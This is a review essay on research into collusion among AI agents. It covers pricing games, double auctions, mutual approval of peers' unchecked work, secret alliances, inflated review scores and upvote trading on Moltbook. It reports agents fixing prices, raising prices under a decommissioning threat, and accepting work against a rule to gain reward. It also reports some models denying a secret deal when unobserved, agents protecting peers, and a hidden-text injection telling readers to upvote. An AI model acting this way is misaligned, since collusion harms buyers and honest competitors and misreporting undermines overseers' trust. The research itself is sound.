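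It is less clear whether the agents punished each other. When a rival cut its price by a dollar, an agent with the profitability prompt cut its own by about 10 cents in the next period, and an agent with the other prompt by about 2 cents. Fish and colleagues call this consistent with reward and punishment, but a seller might also follow a rival's price down to keep its customers. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) describes a stricter test. The researchers copy the market and both agents partway through a run, make one seller cut its price in the copy, and compare the two versions over the next few periods. They count the rival's reaction as punishment only if it is statistically significant and the cut is unprofitable for the seller that made it.

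### How easily does the collusion break down?

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how differences between sellers affect collusion. They used a DeepSeek reasoning model with 32 billion parameters and ran each condition ten times. Two agents told to value the future highly (δ = 0.95) priced 22% above the competitive level, while two agents told to ignore it (δ = 0) priced at that level. Mixed pairs priced 10% above it. By contrast, Fish and colleagues told their agents only that earlier profit is better than later profit, and the average price hardly moved. A vague instruction to be impatient may therefore do little to prevent collusion.

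Hiding the rival's past prices from one seller reduced the price rise to 7%. When the model faced a Q-learning program instead, the rise was 2% if the program had stopped learning and 8% if it was still learning. But pairing the model with a smaller, 14-billion-parameter version still produced a 21% rise. The larger model held a steady price, and the smaller one came to follow it. Using different models may therefore offer little protection if they reason in similar ways.

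When Keppo and colleagues added sellers, they reported prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. They calculated all three percentages from the two-seller competitive price of $1.47, but in their demand formula the competitive price falls as sellers join. The table therefore uses the competitive price that the formula gives for each number of sellers.

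| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

By this measure, three sellers reached the full monopoly price and four did about as well as two. Five sellers never settled on a common price within 1,000 periods, and the $1.51 is the average of the lowest prices in the final period. Adding sellers weakened collusion, but less than the reported percentages suggest.

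How an operator sets up an agent can matter as much as which model it uses. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that prices depended on how agents received their history, whether they could see rivals' prices, and other design choices. Agents with some designs moved towards competitive prices even against copies of themselves. Keppo and colleagues found that telling two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion lowered their prices from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it.

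### What happens when sellers can talk?

Agents that can exchange messages can collude explicitly. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, simulated a market in which five buyers bid and five sellers named asking prices for 30 rounds. Each unit was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1. In 10 of the 20 sessions, each seller could send one message per round to the other sellers.

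Sellers who could message each other asked for higher prices, and their asking prices moved closer together. Their average sale price was $90.52, compared with $87.71 for sellers who couldn't. Their total profit was lower, at $451 compared with $613, presumably because fewer buyers accepted. In both comparisons, the two groups' ranges of uncertainty overlap. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the sellers tried to collude than that they profited from it.

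Pressure had a larger effect. When a message from the chief executive threatened to decommission agents that failed to keep their margins healthy, the average sale price rose to $96.26. Telling sellers that an overseer was reading their messages lowered it to $86.24, but when sellers faced both, it was still $96.16.

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a forum post, describes deals closer to endorsement trading. Three sellers and three buyers traded in eight-round auctions with an optional chat. Some sellers agreed to take turns winning, giving up a sale now in return for one later. Others arranged matching bids and asking prices with a particular buyer. Another language model rated the games for illegal conduct. The share of games that scored at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. These shares depend on the rating model's judgement,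 but the chat messages contain plain offers to fix prices.

Sellers can also collude by dividing up the market. In experiments by Lin and colleagues (2024), which *Sticky Collusion* summarises, language-model firms that sold several goods did this without being told to. One firm might concentrate on one good and leave another to its rival, so each faces less competition. Agents that split up a services marketplace would find it easier to trade endorsements, since they would no longer be rivals.

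### How do endorsements differ from prices?

Colluders need to see what their partners do. Sellers can usually see each other's prices, but an agent on a marketplace with anonymous ratings cannot tell who rated it. It is more like the seller in Keppo and colleagues' experiment who could not see its rival's prices.

If one of four colluding sellers cheats, the other three can punish it only by starting a price war that also hurts them, because a price cut affects every competitor. An endorsement goes to one recipient, so an agent can stop endorsing a cheat and keep trading endorsements with everyone else. The threat is also more believable, since withholding an endorsement saves effort, whereas cutting a price gives up profit. However, it works only if the cheat would still benefit from more endorsements. A seller in a price war loses sales immediately, while an agent that stops receiving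 endorsements keeps the ratings it already has.

Price collusion and traded endorsements both hurt buyers, but they affect competitors differently. High prices help all sellers, including those outside the cartel, who can win customers by charging slightly less. Traded endorsements hurt honest competitors, who therefore have a reason to report the ring.

Price collusion also requires most of the sellers in a market to take part, because buyers can go to anyone who charges less. Calvano and colleagues found that Δ fell from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Endorsement trading requires only two agents, even in a marketplace of thousands, and a larger marketplace gives each agent more potential partners. So the fact that prices are hard to fix among many sellers doesn't imply that endorsement trading will be rare.

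The pricing studies show that agents with an ordinary instruction to make money can settle into a pattern that benefits them at others' expense, even without exchanging messages. They do not show that agents would discover endorsement trading. Every seller has to set a price and can arrive at a high one by chance, but an agent may have no reason to rate anyone until its operator or the marketplace asks for a rating.

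The doubt about punishment applies to endorsements too. Two agents that give everyone five stars will give each other five stars, just as sellers can keep prices high without enforcing them. Researchers could adapt the pricing tests to distinguish traded endorsements from general leniency, for example by withholding one agent's ratings in a copy of the run and comparing its partner's ratings with those in the original. They could also measure whether an agent would do better if it stopped giving ratings, and move each agent to a new partner. The pilot tests in *Sticky Collusion*, which used a pricing game and an auction, failed because new agents did not compete by default, so the researcher could not tell lasting collusion from their usual behavior. A test of endorsement trading would likewise need agents that rate honestly when they first meet.

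## Do AI agents return favours in controlled experiments?

Agents trade endorsements when one endorses another because the other has endorsed it, or because it expects an endorsement in return. The donation games that Zhu and colleagues ran cannot show this, because no pair meets twice, so no agent can repay one that helped it. Other researchers have come closer, with experiments in which agents vote for each other's proposals, approve each other's work, share each other's posts or join secret alliances.

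### Voting for those who voted for you

In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) built a game in which language models write laws together. The agents read a short case about regulating AI, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. In each of five rounds, every agent proposes a rule, argues for it and votes for one proposal, which may be its own. A winning proposal earns its author 10 points, and a tie earns 5. All the agents can see past votes and scores, so a vote for another agent's rule is a public endorsement of a competitor.

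The researchers measured repayment with a Reciprocity Index:

Reciprocity Index = votes returned / opportunities to return a vote

An agent has an opportunity to return a favour when another agent voted for it in the previous round. If an agent has four opportunities in a game and votes back once, its index is 0.25.

Hota and Jokinen used ten open models. The index averaged 0.45 in games where five copies of the same model played together and 0.16 in games where ten different models did.

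Part of this gap comes from group size. An agent that votes at random returns a given vote 20% of the time when there are five proposals and 10% of the time when there are ten.

Self-votes may explain some of the rest. The definition does not exclude an agent that votes for itself twice in a row, and agents often voted for themselves when the whole group was copies of one model. Llama 2 did so in 87% of rounds in such a group, while most models in mixed groups did so in 15–33%. The researchers' measure of network density seems to count self-votes. It is 0.25 for groups of five, which is five votes divided by the 20 possible links between different agents, even though many of those votes were self-votes. If the Reciprocity Index also counts them, it partly measures self-promotion.

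Habit could also raise the index. Agents in one-model groups voted for the same agent as in the previous round 57% of the time, compared with 28% in mixed groups. Two agents that keep voting for each other because each rates the other's rules highly look the same as two that repay each other's votes. A researcher could separate habit from reciprocity by comparing how often A votes for B after B has voted for A with how often A does so after B has voted for someone else.

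The mixed groups provide better evidence because they played 24 games, while each model played four against its own copies. The mixed groups' index of 0.16 is only slightly above the 0.10 expected from random voting.

### Approving work that the rule says to reject

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, studied agents that check each other's work. *Sticky Collusion* uses the same game, as do Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*. Two agents play ten episodes, each with four steps:

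1. Each agent does its own task, such as checking a Python function for bugs. The software keeps a log of everything the agent did.
2. The agents exchange messages for five rounds, with at most 200 characters per message.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows an agent to accept only if it has received the other's complete log.
4. Each agent learns its reward and whether its verdict was right, then writes a private note that it can read in later episodes.

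The logs are typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but an agent can send only 1,000 characters per episode. The log therefore never arrives, and an agent that follows the rule must always reject.

The reward favours accepting work over rejecting it when an agent judges without the log. An agent earns 10 points if it correctly judges the other agent's work, and another 10 if the other agent correctly judges its work. In the runs by Luo and colleagues, 87% of the work was correct, so an agent that accepts without the log earns an average of 8.7 points from its verdict, while one that rejects earns 1.3.

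Across ten models, the two agents accepted each other's work without the log at least once in 93.6% of games. When Luo and colleagues reanalysed a fifth of the original task sequences, the share of episodes with mutual acceptance ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. It was 82% for Claude Opus 4.6, which did its own tasks best.

Mutual approval sometimes begins with an agreement in the agents' messages. For example, one Gemini agent pointed out that full logs would not fit and proposed that both accept if the conclusions seemed reasonable. More often, it begins when an agent privately relaxes the rule after learning that its rejections were wrong. *Sticky Collusion* examined 45 pairs that had started approving each other. Only nine had begun with a stated agreement, and none of the 15 GPT-6 Luna pairs had.

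The agents' private notes show the change. In the original games, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without a log. When an agent had been rejecting, it accepted in the next episode 64% of the time after such a note, compared with 11% after other notes.

### Was the approval an exchange?

In *Sticky Collusion*, accepting raises an agent's expected reward by 7.4 points whatever its partner does, whereas endorsing in the donation game lowers the agent's own payoff. Two agents can therefore end up approving each other without either caring how the other votes, so mutual approval under this reward does not prove an exchange of favours. When the reward was removed from the start, none of 45 new pairs approved each other in any of 450 episodes.

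If agents were repaying each other, they would accept less often when their partner mostly refused. Luo and colleagues paired an untrained Qwen3.6 agent with one they had trained to follow the rule. The trained agent accepted only 8.5% of the time, but the untrained agent still accepted 69.0% of the time, compared with 72.5% when its partner was also untrained. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 13.5 points to a rise of 5.5. The untrained agent may therefore have responded slightly, but most of its acceptances did not depend on its partner accepting in return.

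*Sticky Collusion* also includes a small experiment in which one agent asks its partner for a favour. In a message to the partner, the sender admits that two tests failed, points out that it accepted the partner's last piece of work, and asks for the same in return. GPT-6 Luna agents that already had a habit of mutual approval accepted the wrong work in 2 of 27 cases, and agents with no shared history accepted it in none of 27. This is close to a direct test of endorsement trading, and the agents almost always refused. However, they stood to lose 10 points for accepting work they knew to be wrong, and the experiment used only one model.

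The same agents did not protect their partners in other ways. When an auditor asked whether the log had arrived, they truthfully answered no in all 60 cases, although the partner lost 10 points as a result. When they could not exchange messages, they accepted in only 4 of 60 cases. Their approval depended on the partner's summary of its evidence, not on the relationship alone.

However, after the reward ended and one partner was replaced by a newcomer that always rejected, the remaining agent's acceptance rate fell from 88% to 73% for GPT-6 Luna and from 100% to 56% for Gemini. These agents may have been withdrawing a favour, or the newcomer's insistence on the full log may have reminded them of the rule.

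Even when agents did not trade approvals, an approval was almost useless for judging whether work was correct. In the runs by Luo and colleagues, 13% of the work was wrong, and 10.5% of the ordinary agents' verdicts were approvals of wrong work. These agents therefore accepted about 81% of the wrong answers and about 71% of the correct ones. A marketplace that paid evaluators in this way could fill up with unearned approvals even if no agents traded them.

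### Sharing teammates' posts

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network with 50 agents. Ten ran a campaign to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, and the other 40 played ordinary users. In one setting, each campaigner knew only its goal. In a second, it also knew who its teammates were. In a third, the campaigners also met every five steps to review their results and agree on a strategy.

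| | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Campaigners' comments that went to teammates | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Network density among campaigners | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Reciprocity among campaigners | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Telling the agents who their teammates were affected these measures about as much as letting them plan together. Each figure averages only three runs, and the researchers did not test these differences for significance.

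Most of the mutual amplification did not depend on knowing who the teammates were. A campaigner's teammates made up 9 of the 49 other accounts, so random choice would have sent them about 18% of its re-shares. Campaigners that knew only their goal sent their teammates 82%. They probably found and shared posts that promoted the same candidate. On a marketplace, agents that simply prefer similar work could produce the same pattern.

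Reciprocity also rises by chance as a network becomes denser. If each agent engages with 60% of the others at random, then any agent it engages with has a 60% chance of engaging with it too. The reported reciprocity is too far below the reported density for both to describe the same one-way links. Density may instead be the share of pairs in which either agent has engaged with the other. If so, chance alone would produce a reciprocity of about 0.49 in the first setting and 0.67 in the other two, close to the reported 0.56, 0.68 and 0.65. The campaigners engaged more with their teammates once they knew who their teammates were, but these figures give little evidence that they favoured teammates who had engaged with them.

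The agents also didn't need repayment, because re-sharing a teammate's post promoted the candidate whether or not the teammate reciprocated. Orlando and colleagues gave all ten agents the same goal, as a single operator might, so the campaign resembles a set of Sybil accounts more than a ring of separate participants. An operator with several agents on a marketplace might get them to endorse each other just by telling them they are on the same side.

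### Accepting a secret alliance

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) gives agents a direct choice about whether to collude. Four agents play a game, and the researchers offer one of them a secret tool that it can share with a partner, either a private message channel or a set of strategic hints. The standard offer describes the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. If the agent accepts, it chooses a partner, and the tool becomes active only if the partner also accepts. Refusing carries no penalty.

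Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools, the message channel and the hints, at least 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B always refused. But when the offer described the same tools without calling them unfair, Claude accepted the message channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Wording that raised ethical concerns reduced acceptance among the larger models to between 0% and 16% for most offers.

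The newer models that Zeng and Rudzicz tested differed more in their responses to the openly unfair offer. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the message channel 6% of the time and the hints 68% of the time. Claude Opus 5 always accepted the channel but never accepted the hints, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused both. All four newer models accepted the channel every time when the wording was neutral. A model's refusal of an offer labelled "unfair" is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse a polite invitation to exchange reviews.

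The instruction to win affected some models' choices. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, though it still always accepted the message channel. The eight open models accepted as often as before.

An alliance also requires the chosen partner to agree. GPT-4.1 accepted every standard offer of hints, but only 3% of these offers led to an alliance, mostly because it usually chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner, which always refused.

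The researchers then watched four small open models use the tools. In one of the games, Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and make a claim about them, and the next player can challenge it. About 74% of the allies' secret messages included a promise not to challenge each other. After the channel opened, the allies' challenge rate fell from 98% to 31%, and their average score rose from 10 to 32 points per game.

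This is an explicit exchange of favours, since each ally gives up challenges and gains protection. The agents made the deal after someone offered them a secret channel and asked them to choose a partner, so the experiment does not show that they would think of it themselves. The researchers also did not make one ally break its promise, so it is unclear whether the other would have retaliated.

Asking agents about their deals may not reveal much. In a follow-up test, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 sometimes denied having accepted a secret tool when an observer could see only their own report, but never when the observer could check the record.

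### Inflating allies' review scores

The experiment closest to endorsement trading in a ranking uses a simulated conference. In *When Reviews Gate Access*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had 50 language-model agents submit papers and review each other's over ten rounds. The conference accepted the 27% of papers with the highest average scores, so a reviewer who raised another agent's score helped a competitor. Each dishonest review also had a 1% chance of being audited, which led to a two-round ban.

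In some versions, the researchers placed ten of the agents in two rings of five. A member reviewing an ally's paper could report its honest score or give the top score. Members gave the top score in 94–98% of these reviews on average, depending on the version. In one version, the researchers told members to count only their own accepted papers as success, and members still gave allies the top score about 95% of the time.

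DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agents could also choose their own allies. They accepted about one in five proposed alliances, ended up with about two allies each, and gave allies the top score in 77–86% of reviews. Most of these agents were therefore willing to inflate scores for their chosen allies, although each inflated score risked a ban.

However, the rules described the option of giving an ally the top score, and each review request identified the allies' papers, so the agents did not invent the arrangement. In the fixed rings, the request did not show how those allies had scored the reviewer's own work, so an agent could not have been rewarding allies that had kept the deal or punishing those that had not. It may have been following the suggestion in the prompt, or favouring members of its group.

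Ring members' treatment of outsiders suggests that group membership mattered. When DeepSeek agents could lower a rival's score, those in a ring did so 75% of the time and other reviewers 12% of the time. Ring members still did so 39% of the time when they had to count only their own papers. Lowering an outsider's score earns no favour from an ally, so repayment does not explain why ring members did it more often.

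### High ratings without a trade

Agents can also rate each other highly because the work is good, because they are lenient, or because they like a familiar style. *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) measured these effects with 12 models. Each model wrote 35 questions, answered all 420, and scored every answer from 1 to 10. Models did not see the scores they had received, so they could not return a high one.

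The scores that models gave each other tracked accuracy well on two existing tests with known answers. The correlation between a model's average score from its peers and its accuracy was 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match) on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 0.87 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models' scores for their own answers were less reliable, with a correlation of 0.54 on TruthfulQA.

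Many of the high peer scores may be deserved. A human rater gave at least 7 out of 10 to 90% of the 588 answers that could be assessed, and two capable agents that rated each other honestly would often exchange high marks. But the correlation between human and peer scores for individual answers was only 0.52, so peer scores may identify the better models over many tasks but be much less reliable for a single task.

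Most models scored their own answers higher than other models did, even with the names hidden. Margalit and colleagues note that this fits earlier evidence that models prefer their own output. Some models may have recognised their own style, but a model that scores every answer generously would also rate its own answers above the average score its peers gave them. Several models showed no such preference or scored themselves lower than others did.

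Margalit and colleagues used only one copy of each model, so they did not test whether copies of the same model overrate each other. The one-model groups in *NomicLaw* do not settle the question either, because their agents could see who had voted for whom.

Showing the models' names raised some scores and lowered others, so a familiar name can change a rating before the agents exchange any favours. Judges also differed in generosity, although correcting for this hardly changed the ranking. A marketplace could make the same correction by comparing each rating with the rater's usual score, so that it doesn't mistake two lenient agents for a collusion ring.

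Loyalty may have a similar effect. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models told about past interactions with another model sometimes acted to protect it, especially if it had been cooperative.

### The missing experiment

A better test would combine features of these experiments. Suppose 20 agents sell short translations on a simulated marketplace. Each has its own instructions, memory and earnings, and aims to win as much work as possible. The instructions do not mention trading favours. A public ranking based on ratings determines who gets the next job, so endorsing another agent helps a competitor.

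After buying a translation, an agent can give it five stars, give it a lower rating or leave no rating. It earns nothing for accuracy, which removes the pressure that Shi, Zhang and Yang built into their game. The researchers supply the translations, including some bad ones, so they know what rating each deserves. They randomly assign an agent to receive either five stars or no rating from its partner, then record whether it gives the partner's next translation five stars.

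Half the agents know their partners' names. The others see new names every round, so they know that someone gave them five stars but cannot tell who. The supplied translations all have a similar style, so that agents cannot recognise one another by their writing. The possible explanations then predict different results:

| If agents … | Partners named | Partners anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| simply like the work | Five stars received make no difference | Five stars received make no difference |
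| become more generous after any good rating | They give more five-star ratings | They give more five-star ratings |
| repay particular partners | They give that partner more five-star ratings | Five stars received make no difference |

The researchers could separate courtesy from tacit collusion by blocking one partner's ratings after several rounds and watching how the other partner rates. They could also allow private messages in some games and look for stated agreements. Running some pairs on the same model and others on different models would show whether agents return favours more often when they share a model.

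The experiment would need many separate games, because decisions within one game influence each other. Suppose receiving five stars raises the chance of giving them from 50% to 60% when partners are named, and has no effect when they are anonymous. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 780 independent decisions in each of the four groups.

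The agents must start out rating honestly, so the researchers would first have to find a model or instructions that produce low ratings for bad work without forbidding trades.

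## Did agents trade upvotes on Moltbook?

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, launched in late January 2026. It gave researchers their first large-scale look at agents endorsing one another outside a controlled experiment.

Moltbook works much like Reddit. Agents write posts in topic communities called submolts, comment on each other's posts, and vote both up or down. Upvotes add to an agent's karma, a public reputation score. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes a homepage leaderboard that ranks agents by karma, so an upvote is an endorsement that can raise an agent's rank. But karma brought an agent no money or work, so agents had less to gain from trading upvotes than they would have had from trading endorsements on a marketplace.

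*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains how agents connected to Moltbook through OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs an AI agent on its owner's computer. An agent registered with a single request to Moltbook's server, and its owner then confirmed the account by email and a post on X. After that, the agent fetched a checklist from Moltbook every few hours, and every 30 minutes from 5 February, and carried out the steps, such as reading the feed, commenting and posting. A separate file encouraged agents to upvote good posts, but the checklist did not include upvoting until about 1 March.

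Meta announced in March that it was buying Moltbook (Fortune, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook*, 2026). The founders joined Meta's AI division, and the newsletter FutureParty reported that users could keep using the site "for now". De Marzo, Marin and Garcia counted more than 4 million posts, 19 million comments and about 185,000 active agents in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026, revised in October). The homepage once showed more than 2.8 million agents, so most registered accounts probably never posted or commented.

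### How often did agents return comments?

Moltbook's public data show how many votes a post received but not who cast them. Researchers have therefore studied comments, whose authors are public. They draw a link from A to B if A has commented on something B wrote, and count the link as returned if B has also commented on something A wrote. For example, if A comments on posts by B, C and D, and only B comments back, there are four links. Two, A to B and B to A, count as returned, so the reciprocity rate is 50%.

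On Moltbook the rate was far lower. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) found a rate of 1.0% in the site's first twelve days, and *The Lobster Tank*, a blog analysis, found almost the same rate over 23 days. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found 4.1%. Zerhoudi and colleagues, and *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), found rates between these in much larger datasets.

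| Study | Dates in 2026 | Agents | Comments | Links returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price and colleagues | 28 Jan – 8 Feb | 15,083 | 192,410 | 1.0% |
| *The Lobster Tank* | 28 Jan – 20 Feb | 41,068 | 335,122 | 1.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 28 Jan – 5 Feb | 27,269 | 345,580 | 4.1% |
| Feng and colleagues | 27 Jan – 28 Feb | 148,335 | 3.2 million | 2.9% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 Jan – 9 Mar | over 120,000 | 6.7 million | 3.3% |

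The 1.0% and 4.1% figures probably differ mainly because the researchers counted different comments. Price and colleagues had only comments made directly on a post, and at most 100 per post. If A comments on B's post and B replies to that comment, their data leave out B's reply, but Zhang and colleagues count it as a returned link. About 11% of the comments in the second dataset were replies to other comments, so part of the 4.1% is agents answering each other in the same thread. *The Lobster Tank* does not explain which comments it counted.

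The rate also depends on the length of the study, because agents have more time to return a comment in a longer one. Price and colleagues found a median rate of about 0.5% for single days, half the rate for the whole period.

These low rates do not mean that agents avoided returning comments. If the links in Price and colleagues' network had fallen at random among its 14,067 agents, only about 0.06% would have been mutual. The actual rate was well above that, although a few very active agents would have raised it by chance. Many links also could not have been mutual, because a mutual link in these data requires both agents to have posted and commented, and only 27% of accounts did both. One account made 2,480 comments without posting. In *The Lobster Tank*, an account called Stromfee made 15% of all comments, far more than the recipients could be expected to return.

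Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their 3.3% figure for comments with 22% for Twitter, but the Twitter figure is for follows, so the two aren't directly comparable. Their Reddit comparisons are more like for like. Authors commented in 8.6% of their own threads on Moltbook, compared with roughly 30–40% on Reddit. Downvotes made up about 0.6% of votes on Moltbook posts (19,340 downvotes against 3.2 million upvotes), compared with the usual 10–20% on Reddit.

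An agent that rarely returns to its own threads will seldom notice who has praised it, so it has few chances to reciprocate. Upvotes are even harder to reciprocate. If agents saw only vote totals, as researchers did, they could not have known who had upvoted them unless the voter also left a comment.

### Who received the upvotes?

Price and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally upvotes were distributed among accounts. The coefficient is 0 if every account has the same number and close to 1 if one account has nearly all of them. It was 0.992 for upvotes, compared with 0.601 for posts. The top 1% of accounts had 97% of the upvotes.

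Some of the upvote totals are hard to believe. One post had 886,840 upvotes, 59 times the number of accounts in the sample. Inflated or faulty counts are a more likely explanation than real votes from that many agents, because Zhang and colleagues never counted more than 10,037 active agents in a 24-hour period. The total was still possible in principle, since Moltbook was claiming more than 1.5 million sign-ups at the time.

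Upvotes were less concentrated in Zerhoudi and colleagues' later, much larger dataset. The top 1% of agents had 43.5% of the upvotes, and no post had more than 7,858. Moltbook may have corrected the earlier totals or removed the posts.

Upvotes can also become concentrated without manipulation. In Price and colleagues' data, the quarter of accounts that arrived first averaged 1,692 upvotes each, and the quarter that arrived last averaged 1.9. A few very large totals inflated the early accounts' average, and the medians were 21 and 1. The early accounts also had more time to collect votes and less competition.

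The Gini coefficient is a poor indicator of vote trading. The median account in the early sample had nine upvotes, so an agent that gained ten from trading partners could have overtaken half the others while hardly changing the coefficient.

### How did accounts inflate their karma?

Some accounts openly offered to trade upvotes, like the conference reviewers who advertise for bidding partners. *The Lobster Tank* mentions "Karma for Karma" posts as typical of the site's noisy first days, but does not report how many there were or whether anyone accepted.

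The highest karma scores did not come from upvotes on posts. The account with the most karma, agent_smith, had 235,871 karma but only 53 upvotes on its posts. Another, donaldtrump, had 104,495 karma and no upvotes. For most well-known agents, karma roughly matched the upvotes on their posts. For example, eudaemon_0 had 8,308 karma and 8,022 upvotes.

Karma also includes votes on comments, but these cannot plausibly explain the gap. The agent_smith account was one of 39 accounts with similar names, which together had 273,606 karma and had made 4,909 comments. To account for that karma, their comments would have needed about 56 upvotes each on average, while the average comment in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data received 0.13.

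*The Lobster Tank* attributes the extra karma to a flaw in Moltbook's voting software that another agent had publicised. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest instead that someone assigned the karma outside the normal voting process. Both analyses probably describe the same accounts, since the five highest scores total about 551,000 in each.

The 39 accounts almost certainly had one operator. Besides their names, they shared an unusually regular pattern of activity, with exactly 197 comments to each of their main targets. *The Lobster Tank* infers that they also upvoted one another, but this cannot be confirmed because votes are anonymous, and an operator able to exploit a software flaw would have little need for partners. The main account held 86% of the group's karma, which fits a single operator trying to top the leaderboard.

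The false karma put agent_smith at the top of the site, but the 39 accounts received almost no comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents with more than 1,000 karma usually attracted many comments, though the karma may be a result of their popularity rather than its cause.

Inflated accounts also make it harder to study what karma means. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between karma and followers, and concluded that karma reliably indicates trust among agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.001. A few accounts with very high karma and few followers could explain much of this difference if only one dataset included them.

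Other accounts commented on hundreds of strangers' posts, usually once or twice each. This resembles the Instagram services that followed strangers in the hope that some would follow back, though *The Lobster Tank* does not establish what the accounts' operators wanted. One account, PoseidonCash, commented on posts by 969 agents and had 123 karma, so few of them can have upvoted it in return. Another, Doormat, commented on posts by 1,086 agents and had 16,256 karma, and returned upvotes are unlikely to explain a total of about 15 per agent.

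One account tried a more direct method, posting the same short greeting 1,884 times with hidden text telling any agent that read it to upvote the post. These posts averaged 0.2 upvotes, compared with 3.8 for the site as a whole. Repetition may explain part of the difference, but posts under 50 characters averaged 1.5 upvotes, and a message for creating digital tokens, which Zhang and colleagues found repeated 2,411 times, had an average score of 1.3. Agents evidently did not upvote just because a stranger's post told them to. But the hidden text offered nothing in return, so its failure does not show how agents would have responded to a trade.

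### Did upvotes change what agents did?

An agent that ignores upvotes has no reason to trade for them. Feng and colleagues tested whether agents posted more after a success. For each of about 45,000 agents with positive karma, they calculated what share of its posts came after its most upvoted one. The share was about 60% for the agents with the most karma and fell to about 35% for those with karma around 5. They conclude that upvotes encouraged agents, especially popular ones, to post.

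However, an agent that paid no attention to upvotes could produce much the same result. Suppose it wrote n posts, and each was equally likely to be the most popular. The expected share of posts after the most popular one would be

(n − 1)/(2n).

This is 33% for an agent with three posts, 45% for one with ten, and almost 50% for one with hundreds, so the 35% may only reflect how little the low-karma agents posted.

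Something else must explain the 60%, and it could be timing rather than encouragement. Older posts have had longer to collect votes, so an agent's most popular post will tend to be an early one. Agents also began checking Moltbook more often on 5 February, so many may have posted more from then on, regardless of the votes they had received.

Feng and colleagues also compared agents' posts with their profile descriptions. After their most popular post, 71% of 9,214 agents wrote posts that matched their descriptions less closely. The researchers interpret this as agents drifting towards whatever earns upvotes. But among agents active for at least a week, the match also weakened steadily from the first day to the seventh, so some of the drift may have happened without any upvotes.

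Other findings suggest that many accounts did not adapt to feedback. Accounts under 136 names kept posting the token message although it earned almost nothing, and the account with the hidden requests repeated its greeting nearly 1,900 times. These accounts may have been simple scripts, in which case their behavior would be weak evidence about agents that use a language model to decide what to post.

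Moltbook's instructions had a clearer effect on posting than on upvoting. In a new checklist around 1 March, Moltbook told agents not to post just because some time had passed, but to upvote anything they genuinely enjoyed. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that posts per day fell by 48%. The share of comments with at least one upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, but the share of posts with at least one fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. The researchers had only four days of data after the change and no comparison group, so the changes in upvoting are weak evidence that the instruction affected it.

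A shared checklist could still start endorsement trading on a large scale. If Moltbook had shown each agent which others had upvoted it, and had added a checklist step telling it to upvote them back, thousands of agents with different owners might have begun trading upvotes without any two of them making a deal.

A randomized experiment would show more reliably whether agents respond to upvotes. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor ran one on a human platform in 2013, and Zerhoudi and colleagues report that a single upvote there made further upvotes 32% more likely. On a site like Moltbook, researchers could upvote randomly chosen posts and compare how much the agents who wrote them posted afterwards with how much other agents did.

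### Who was behind the accounts?

Zhang and colleagues looked for accounts that might share an operator and found that 3,734 agents (13.7%) had at least one warning sign, such as numbered names, identical posts or activity at the same times. One family had 141 numbered accounts. Two other accounts, VoiceOfContext and FaithfulWitness, were both active in 61 of the 64 ten-minute periods in which either was active.

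Some of these signs don't require a common operator. The researchers counted agents that replied to their own posts, which takes only one account. Many unrelated people may also have posted the same token message to get the tokens. But an operator who varied the agents' names and posts could have escaped notice, so the true share could be higher or lower than 13.7%.

Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded the opposite, that Moltbook had no bot farms, because only eight of the 106,916 agent-linked X accounts they examined were linked to more than one agent. But 71% of the X accounts had no description and only a default picture, and the median account had no followers. One person could have created many of them, so a separate X account for each agent does not prove that each agent had a separate owner.

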